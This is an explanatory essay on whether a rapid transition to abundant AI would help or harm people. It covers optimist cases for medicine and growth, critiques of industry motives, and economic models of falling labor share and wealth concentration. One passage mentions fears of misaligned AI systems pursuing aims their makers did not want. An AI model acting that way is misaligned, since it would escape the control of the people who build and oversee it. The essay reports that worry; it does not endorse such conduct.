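# Whether a rapid transition to abundant AI would be good or bad, and how far gut intuition can help to judge it

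## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

A rapid transition to abundant AI is a hypothetical change in which artificial intelligence becomes able to do most economically valuable work cheaply and in very large quantities, within years rather than generations. Economists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether it will happen, and those who expect it disagree about whether it would be good. Most people who hear it described immediately feel that it would be wonderful or dreadful, and part of the dispute is how much weight that gut intuition deserves as evidence.

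In a hypothetical family of four a few years into such an economy, the mother used to process insurance claims and the father used to keep a building firm's accounts. Neither has to work now. A medical consultation costs them next to nothing, and the grandmother is alive because of a drug that AI systems designed. The children have a patient tutor in every subject.

The same family, on the same day, has no wage and no prospect of one. They live on a monthly payment set by the government, which gets its revenue from a few companies that own data centers and needs neither the parents' taxes nor their labor. If the payment shrinks, they can't put pressure on the government by striking, because they have no work to withhold. They can still vote, but it is less clear than before why officials should care about the result.

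Both descriptions fit the same technology and could be true of the family at once. Which one dominates depends on things the technology doesn't determine, such as who owns the machines and whether anyone can take the payment away.

### What the terms mean

*Abundant AI* means AI that can do most economically valuable work and is available in very large quantity at low cost. The quantity and the cost matter as much as the ability. A machine that could do any job but cost more to run than a surgeon's salary would change few livelihoods. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence becomes "easily reproducible and abundant".

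A *rapid transition* is a change from today's economy to one of abundant AI within years, or a decade or two at most. To illustrate that pace, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compresses the technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Because people would not speed up to match, the paper also describes a version in which the century runs at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

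*Transformative AI* is a term about effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the funder Open Philanthropy as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed version, which any of these would satisfy:

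- AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

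Only the item about jobs resembles abundant AI. For example, a surveillance system that radically changed politics but left everyone employed would count as transformative without any abundance.

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a higher bar than it may seem. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes from the Black Death and both world wars. Talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The term "transformative AI" is still loose, so two people who expect it may expect quite different things. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four rival definitions, including Karnofsky's, and finds all of them somewhat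 ambiguous. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a far stricter definition, which requires AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about this subject often go wrong because people are discussing different questions: whether the transition will happen, whether it would be good, and how confident anyone can be about either. Someone who replies to "AI will make everyone rich" with "AI is overhyped" may be right, but hasn't addressed how abundance would affect people if it came.

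Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that whether AI will transform society comes logically before whether the transformation would help or harm, and that public debate routinely skips the first question for the more dramatic second one. Researchers can also skip it deliberately. When Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek convened economists at Stanford in September 2025, they asked participants to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows in their own field. This is a reasonable way to study the second question, as long as nobody reads the results as evidence on the first.

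The question of whether the transition will happen also has two parts: whether AI will become abundant, and whether it will change the economy quickly. Someone can expect the first and deny the second, since AI might become capable of most work and still take decades to change the economy.

The question about confidence matters because people have to act before they know the outcome. The standard tool for this is *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year, and a transition would give it an 80 percent chance of $120,000 and a 20 percent chance of $10,000. Its expected income is $96,000 plus $2,000, or $98,000, far more than it earns now. But if the chance of the good outcome is really 50 percent, the figure drops to $65,000, and at about 45 percent the advantage disappears. Nobody knows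 which percentage to use. Dollars may also be the wrong measure, since the household could lose its political voice whether or not it keeps its income.

### Four measures of good and bad

That last worry is one reason not to judge the transition by a single score. "Good" can refer to average living standards, how they are distributed, who holds power, or whether people's lives go well. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists economic growth, income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being as separate "grand challenges", among nine in all.

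Average living standards are the easiest to quantify, usually as gross domestic product (GDP) per person, but even this figure can mislead. If a free AI consultation replaces a doctor's visit that cost $200, measured output falls by $200 even though the patient may be no worse off.

A useful starting point for discussing distribution is the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 in three scenarios with different assumptions about AI. In the most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while the labor share falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

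Suppose an economy would have produced 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. With AI it produces 132, of which workers receive 45 percent, or 59.4, and owners receive 72.6. Average income is about a third higher, but workers as a group gain nothing, while owners gain more than 80 percent. In the same scenario, wages in cognitive occupations, such as office and professional jobs, end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent higher. An accountant and an electrician could therefore accurately give opposite accounts of the same boom. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios, which show what follows from the assumptions.

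The labor share measures how income is split between work and ownership, but not how many people share in the ownership. To measure how unequally income or wealth is distributed, economists often use the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The average gap between two randomly chosen households is twice the Gini coefficient times the mean, so these figures imply an average gap of 84 percent of the mean income and one and a half times the mean wealth. Because wealth is distributed much more unequally than income, it matters whether income comes from work or from owning things.

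Power can vary independently of both. A ruler whom nobody can remove might pay everyone a generous and equal income, and the Gini coefficient would be 0. In the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously both a future with enough material wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy and a future of AI-enabled autocracies that last for a very long time, and these could be the same future.

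Whether lives go well is the vaguest of the four measures, and arguably the reason the other three matter. A family could be rich, equal to its neighbors and in full possession of its political rights and still find its days empty, or it could be poorer than it hoped and very glad to have the free time. Two people can agree on every forecast about income and politics and still disagree about whether the result is good, because they weigh these measures differently and there is no agreed way to compare a cured disease with a vote that counts for less.

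### The main camps

The camps do not all answer the same question, so they are hard to compare on a single scale from optimist to pessimist.

- Optimists expect abundance to improve health and living standards enormously. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is the best-known statement of this view. He runs the AI company Anthropic, and he thinks most people underestimate how radical the benefits could be and how bad the risks could be.
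- Economists such as Growiec and colleagues expect faster growth whose gains go mostly to a narrow group, unless governments redistribute them.
- Another camp worries chiefly about power: that whoever controls the most capable AI could take over a state or the world, or that people could lose influence bit by bit as institutions stop depending on them.
- Some doubt that people would thrive in a world that no longer needs their work, even with plenty of money.
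- Many AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton among them, signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. The usual fear is of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not want.
- Skeptics deny that AI will transform society on anything like this scale, or deny that anyone can make useful predictions so far ahead.

Others reject the choice between utopia and dystopia. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) reproduced, they complain that utopians and dystopians alike tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. They do expect profound effects. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, which happens slowly and leaves many chances to steer. MacAskill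 and Moorhouse, by contrast, expect an explosion of progress, but they also reject all-or-nothing thinking. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI would leave many ways for things to go well or badly.

### Why the evidence is thin

Karnofsky counts two transitions of comparable size in the last 10,000 years or so, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The agricultural revolution mostly happened before anyone kept records, so the industrial revolution is the only well-documented case. Its machines still needed people to run them, which abundant AI might change.

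Extending trends doesn't fill the gap. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from coal production early in the twentieth century, expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasts can also be too low. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted a leveling-off curve to internet adoption and anticipated a ceiling of around 72 percent. Use in the United States is now about 92 percent. Modis had offered the figure as notional, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the shape of the curve the forecaster picks.

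The world gets only one transition to abundant AI, so nobody can compare outcomes with and without it, as a drug trial does across thousands of patients. Forecasters normally improve by finding out that they were wrong, but here the answers come late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports predictions for 2030 and 2050 from leading economists and other groups. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. Assuming that it happens, their 80 percent range for annual US growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. So much of the uncertainty would remain even if we knew how fast AI would progress.

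Published scenarios vary even more widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. In one, from the bank Goldman Sachs, AI eventually adds 7 percent to annual world output over a ten-year period. In another, growth reaches 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. At that rate the economy would double in under three years, compared with 34 years at the historical rate of about 2 percent.

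Some evidence suggests that AI's social effects, which are the issue here, are harder to predict than the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in 2021 described what 2026 would look like. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and his predictions about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. This is limited evidence, because it concerns one forecaster and his critics chose the example. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that anyone can predict the politics of the 2030s from trends in AI capabilities.

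It is hard to find a well-informed group of AI forecasters with no stake in the answer. Amodei's company sells AI. Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios through an institute that belongs to the same company, with a note that the views are their own. Agrawal's disclosure statement, published by NBER, the US economics research organization, lists shares in technology companies and paid speaking. When Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, he relied on three technical advisors who were close friends, including Amodei. He warned that they were not a representative sample. These ties don't make the forecasts false, and people who know a technology well will often have a stake in it.

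Surveys of experts are also prone to selection bias, since people who find the topic important are more likely to reply. Fisher and Severini note that one influential survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 31 percent. Karnofsky complained that most respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Some of the disagreement may not be about evidence. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and linked his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

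Forecasts can also affect what happens. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states that believe highly capable AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this belief will be a large part of the reason.

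## The case that abundant AI would make life far better

The optimistic case starts from a shortage. Few people can design a vaccine or a power station, training them takes decades, and each of them can only work on so much at once. Optimists think this shortage of skilled thinking holds back science and production more than almost anything else, and that AI would end it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

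1. Scarce intelligence limits how fast people make discoveries and how much they produce.
2. Abundant AI removes that limit, since anyone with enough computers can run more copies of it.
3. Discoveries and output multiply, and some of the discoveries make AI itself better and cheaper.
4. The new medicine and wealth spread widely enough that disease and poverty recede.

Someone could accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. They might agree that AI would multiply discoveries, for instance, but expect that much of the world would never get the resulting drugs.

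Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is the fullest version of the argument. In a shorter version, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman argues that intelligence and energy have always been the two limits on human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen calls AI at least as important as electricity and microchips. According to a summary by NAB Amplify, he expects AI to tutor children and advance medicine, and considers developing it a moral obligation. Like Amodei, Altman and Andreessen have a financial interest in AI. Altman runs OpenAI, and Andreessen cofounded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Shin (2023) notes.

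Andreessen denies that AI will cause job losses. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks the world will be getting rich so quickly that governments can consider policies that were never realistic before.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work for weeks on its own, and can order materials and direct experiments through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even one million copies at 10 times human speed would supply as much thinking as ten million people. By comparison, *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, counts a little over 500,000 life sciences researchers in the United States.

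Amodei's boldest claims are about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, typically a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Examples include CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, five to ten years would bring the number that now takes 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

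Amodei gives two reasons to think smarter researchers would make these discoveries ten times as often. The first is that the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, often on small budgets, which looks more like skill than luck. The second is that discoveries are often delayed. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This example is suggestive, but it is much easier to see in hindsight which curiosity mattered, and biologists spent some of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria.

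He expects that within five to ten years of such an AI's arrival, medicine will prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, so a cure that arrived even a few years sooner would save a great many lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this point into an argument about speed.

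Some of these forecasts extend existing trends, with varying degrees of support. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and another century at that pace would lower them by 87 percent. Amodei thinks a reduction of 95 percent or more is possible. That would take almost 150 years at the current pace, so he is counting on somewhat more than a compressed century. His suggestion that the human lifespan could double to 150 has weaker support. Life expectancy did nearly double in the twentieth century, but largely because fewer children died, as he acknowledges. We can learn little about keeping 100-year-olds alive from saving children from measles. He does have some direct evidence, since existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent.

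### What extra intelligence can't speed up

Amodei doesn't think that intelligence can do everything. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. An economy with plenty of intelligence would also run short of other things, and he lists five factors that could hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
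- The data may not exist. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and politics. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked, and both spread much less than they could have.
- Physical laws set some absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

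He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing tests on cells that replace tests on live animals. He and more cautious biologists differ mainly on how long that would take.

McCarty shares the hope but thinks that Amodei mostly passes over the tools that laboratories need. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet biologists still don't know what hundreds of its genes do. McCarty also quotes the scientist Sam Rodriques, whose lab spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket. A cleverer researcher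 might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if a person or robot could notice an oily film on the dish.

Suppose a new therapy takes ten years, five of thinking and five of waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the therapy still takes five and a half years, which is less than twice as fast. Amodei answers that many projects can run in parallel, so a hundred therapies might arrive together even though each would take just as long. That seems right to the extent that the number of laboratories and volunteers grows with the number of ideas.

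### How growth compounds

Differences in growth rates that look modest have huge effects if they last. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year for 20 years becomes about 1.5 times as large, while one that grows by 15 percent a year becomes about 16 times as large. A household income of $60,000 that grew at the same rate as the economy would reach about $89,000 in the slower case and about $980,000 in the faster one.

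Altman gives reasons why growth might speed up that much. AI helps researchers build better AI, and it might let them do a decade's research in a year. Robots could also build more robots, along with the chip factories and data centers that run them. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity as machines take over building data centers. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity behind almost 20,000 queries, though an agent that works for days uses far more electricity than a single query.

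Other optimists emphasize coordination. An AI agent could read every job vacancy in the country, which no job seeker can do, and bargain with the employers' agents.

A growth rate of 15 percent for 20 years would be far outside experience. Amodei's best precedent is the East Asian economies that sustained about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP per person is about $2,000, to China's current level (around $13,000) in five to ten years. Ten years at 20 percent would turn $2,000 into about $12,400, so the claim holds only at the slow end of his range. The region's population is also growing by about 2.5 percent a year, which would reduce the result to about $9,700 per person, still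 nearly five times the current level. He presents the scenario as a goal and doesn't expect it to happen by default.

### Evidence from mathematics and medicine

In October 2024, Amodei's essay described an AI that didn't exist yet, one that could prove unsolved theorems. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for roughly 90 years. Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI put thousands of AI agents on the problem.

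Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. People also dispute whether OpenAI can take the credit, which matters to the optimists' case because it leaves some doubt about how much of the solution OpenAI's agents found themselves. Even so, few people in 2024 expected AI to contribute this much to such a problem so soon.

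Medicine is closer to what most people would want from abundant AI. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British generalists solved 19.9 percent of the 304 cases, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They would presumably have done better with that help, so the AI's lead of more than four to one probably overstates its advantage over ordinary medical practice. Microsoft also has an interest in the result. But the restrictions affected only the doctors' score, and 85 percent is high for cases this difficult.

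### From proofs to patients, buildings and governments

Mathematics avoids almost every limit on Amodei's list. A proof requires no laboratory and nobody's permission, and a computer can check it. Mathematics is therefore close to the best case for AI, and success there is weaker evidence about how AI will do in fields where people have to wait for physical processes or for each other.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a good example. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac put that question to people who work with fluids. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specializing in turbulence, answered "not much". Engineers already treat the equations as an approximation that works well in ordinary conditions, and the case in which the equations break down is too contrived to occur in a real machine. Others in the article thought the proof's methods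 might be useful later, in ways that are hard to foresee.

Beroz also says that developing a new airplane takes about a decade and costs up to $30 billion, with roughly half the time and money spent on physical prototypes and wind tunnels. If AI did everything else instantly, the plane would still take about five years. But he blames the need for prototypes on bad simulation software, so an AI that wrote better software could shorten those five years too. Amodei expects AI to find ways around physical limits like this. Construction has fewer such workarounds, because concrete has to harden and neighbors can object to the plans.

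The diagnosis study also leaves out much of what makes medicine slow. A patient in a written case doesn't forget symptoms or miss an appointment. Journal cases usually have a diagnosis that someone eventually found, but for some real patients no doctor can find one. And a correct diagnosis of Alzheimer's doesn't help much until there is a treatment.

New treatments need clinical trials, which Amodei argues are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. There is a good statistical basis for this, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect. Doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been justified. However, those trials took place in a pandemic, when infections in the comparison group added up within weeks.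 A stronger drug reduces the size of a trial much more than the wait for results. A trial of a pill that prevented Alzheimer's perfectly might need few volunteers, but researchers would still have to wait years to see who became ill. To avoid that wait, they would need an early biological sign that reliably predicts the disease, and validating the sign takes time too.

Extra intelligence seems to help least in government. An AI could quickly draft an excellent housing law, but a legislature full of homeowners could still vote it down. Amodei is less confident about this area than about biology. He mentions corruption and weak institutions, and he doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy to AI. But he sees a use for AI in helping people claim every benefit they're legally entitled to, which needs no major political change.

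### The argument from history

The industrial revolution is the optimists' best precedent. Machines took over much of people's physical work, and the measures of well-being that Muehlhauser charted rose further than at any earlier time on record. Altman adds that people are bad at judging such changes in advance. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games, since we have plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries.

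The usual objection is that the gains from industrialization depended on politics as much as technology. Wages in early industrial Britain lagged behind output for decades. Workers' lives improved as they formed unions and won the vote, Parliament restricted child labor, and cities built sewers.

I think both sides are partly right and disagree less than it seems. Parliament could hardly have shared out wealth that the factories had not produced, so technology was necessary. But if reform was necessary too, then a boom in output doesn't show that poverty will fall. Ordinary people also had some leverage then, because factory owners needed workers and governments needed soldiers. Abundant AI could take much of that leverage away, which favors the critics.

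Some benefits can spread without a political fight. Cell phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, as Amodei points out, and a malaria vaccine that people need only once would be far easier to distribute than a drug they must take at each infection. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Lockwood, annotating the essay, objects that existing medicine still hasn't reached much of the world's population and that AI could widen the gap. Amodei accepts that this could happen and says it would be a "terrible moral failure". He expects citizens of rich democracies to demand access, but this works only if their governments still have reason to listen.

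### Whose interests the vision serves

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects on different grounds. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), he argues that talk of coming superintelligence is "a strategy for power". He mainly criticizes the idea that such AI is inevitable and might destroy us, which he thinks makes its builders look indispensable and helps them avoid regulation. But he makes the same charge about promised benefits. When critics raise AI's energy use, he writes, companies reply that AI may solve climate change. Private investors keep the gains if the promises come true, but the public is left with much of the bill if they don't.

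Disconnect made a similar complaint about Andreessen in 2023, noting that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. Amodei anticipated this suspicion, and gives the risk of sounding like a propagandist as one reason Anthropic has said relatively little about AI's benefits.

The best reply to O'Sullivan is that a motive for saying something doesn't make it false. Drug companies profit from vaccines, and the vaccines work. His theory also fits almost anything the companies might say. Fortune (2026) reported that early in 2026 Amodei published a second essay, warning that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years and be the most serious national security threat in a century. O'Sullivan would presumably count this as marketing, as he does earlier warnings. If hopeful and fearful claims both help the companies sell AI, we can't tell which claims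 are justified just by knowing that the companies have something to sell.

One of his arguments does concern the facts. He says researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, and that the date keeps getting pushed back. That was a fair reason for doubt, but the mathematics of 2026 has weakened it considerably.

Commercial interest may show more in what an author plays down than in outright falsehoods. Altman's plan is to first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want, and then make superintelligence cheap and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. Those are very large conditions, and the word "gentle" in his essay's title seems to play them down. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it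 won't be.

O'Sullivan's argument is stronger on who is harmed before the benefits arrive. He describes Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company releases nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde into the air. A cure for cancer in the 2030s might well be worth more than clean air in one neighborhood now, but the people of Boxtown didn't agree to that exchange, and nobody has guaranteed them the cure.

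## The case that most people would lose their economic share

Most households have little to sell except their work, so they share in economic growth mainly through wages. Some economists think abundant AI could stop wages from providing that share, even during an enormous boom.

The best-known version of the argument is by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from a claim that the French economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. Piketty argued that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future:

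1. Until now, machines have needed people to run them, so the accumulation of capital has raised wages.
2. Advanced AI and robots would remove that need.
3. As machines multiplied, the share of income going to their owners would rise toward 100 percent.
4. People's incomes would then depend on what they own, and ownership is far more unequal than pay.
5. Those who save the most would pull further and further ahead.

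They make no claim about when this would happen.

### Why accumulating capital has raised wages

A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and almost nothing from a third. If the owners of hammers keep buying more, the rent on each hammer falls, while carpenters become scarcer relative to hammers and better paid. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who sell water in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so the well owners end up poorer as a group and the people who buy water benefit.

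Capital and labor are *gross complements* if more capital raises the labor share, as in this example, and *gross substitutes* if more capital lowers it. Piketty believed they had been substitutes for centuries, but the evidence is mostly against this. In 2019, Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. If machines could already multiply without much human help, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

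Piketty's own evidence was that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, even though capital was unusually scarce. Wartime destruction and heavy regulation could explain that.

### A worked example

Economists often use this formula for what an economy produces:

Y = (aK^t + (1−a)L^t)^(1/t)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The weight *a* sets how much capital matters, and *t* sets how easily capital can replace labor. Capital and labor are gross complements if *t* is negative and gross substitutes if it is between 0 and 1. If *t* is exactly 1, machines can replace workers at a fixed rate, however many have already been replaced.

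Let *a* be 0.4 and let K and L both be 1. Output is then 1, and if workers earn what their labor adds to output, they receive 60 percent of it. Now let capital grow to 100 while the number of workers stays the same:

| *t* | Output | Labor share | Wage | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 99% | 2.7 times as high | falls by 97% |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 13% | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |
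| 1 | 40.6 | 1.5% | unchanged | 100 times as high |

When *t* is 0.5, the labor share collapses, but workers earn considerably more than when *t* is −1 and they receive almost all income. A falling share therefore doesn't imply a falling wage. People who say that workers would "lose out" may mean either. Trammell and Patel mainly make a claim about shares, and they note that wages might even be very high after full automation.

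In this formula, more capital never lowers wages, but a change in technology can. Suppose the economy has 100 units of capital and a breakthrough raises *t* from −1 to 1. Output grows from 1.7 to 40.6, while wages fall by almost two thirds, back to where they began. If the breakthrough had raised *t* only to 0.5, wages would have risen by about two thirds. Real technologies don't change a single number overnight, but workers may benefit greatly from machines that can almost replace them and still be hurt by machines that can replace them completely.

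### From earnings to ownership

The US Gini coefficients cited earlier, 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, are Trammell and Patel's figures. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

They expect wealth inequality to go higher because people own different kinds of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a modest house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots, so it would gain much less value than company shares. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, while the bottom half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

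Trammell and Patel suggest that if governments do little to redistribute, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. A society would have that coefficient if 5 percent of people split all the income equally and everyone else got nothing. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They offer 0.95 as an illustration and don't derive it.

It also assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year, and one reinvests 90 percent of the returns while the other reinvests half. After 50 years the first fortune has grown to 74 times its size and the second to only 11 times. In the past, new entrepreneurs displaced old fortunes, and an heir who had spent everything could get a job. If AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs and employees, and somebody owns those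 systems, both of these ways to gain wealth largely disappear. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up, since their cheap labor would no longer attract investment.

Small investors may also earn less on what they do save. Many fast-growing companies sell shares only to insiders and large funds, and the portion of US corporate capital in privately held firms has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. This trend could reverse if AI makes it easier to pool small savings.

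### What people could still earn

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every job and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands, so computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because computing power is more valuable in other uses.

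Wages stay above zero in this model because computing power always costs something. A worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If software needed $20 of computing an hour to do an accountant's job, no employer would pay an accountant more than $20 an hour. This ceiling applies to supplementary work too, because a higher wage would make it worth automating. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

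How soon that would happen depends on how much computing capacity exists and how much each job requires. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 as of 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold from that level, and even then, in the model, workers could still receive up to half of all income. Their share would collapse much sooner if software could do most jobs with far less computation than a brain uses, as it already does with arithmetic.

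Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things exactly as before, they would earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy total wages outside the zone can't be lower. Particular workers could still lose heavily.

Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, firms automate a task as soon as the software works. When they automate someone's last remaining task, that person's pay drops at once. A rapid transition to abundant AI seems closer to the second case.

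Growiec and colleagues separate hardware from the instructions it follows, which Restrepo combines. In their model, chips, robots and other machines always need instructions, but either people or AI can provide them. If people must still provide some of the essential instructions, human labor becomes the scarce input and keeps a substantial share of income in the long run, though inequality could rise for quite a while first. The labor share goes to zero only if AI can provide all of the essential instructions, not just most of them.

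The share of income going to AI software also falls to zero in the fully automated case, because software can be copied onto new machines but the machines themselves have to be built. AI companies might earn a great deal at first, but the owners of chips and robots would end up with almost all the income. Trammell and Patel emphasize young AI companies and their proprietary technology more. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to replace lost wages by buying shares.

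Other economists have looked for an essential task that might stay human. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that many physical tasks people find easy are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model and finds that physical work can keep the labor share above zero, however much computing power grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the lasting bottleneck is human verification, meaning checking that the AI did what somebody wanted, and argues against Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed".

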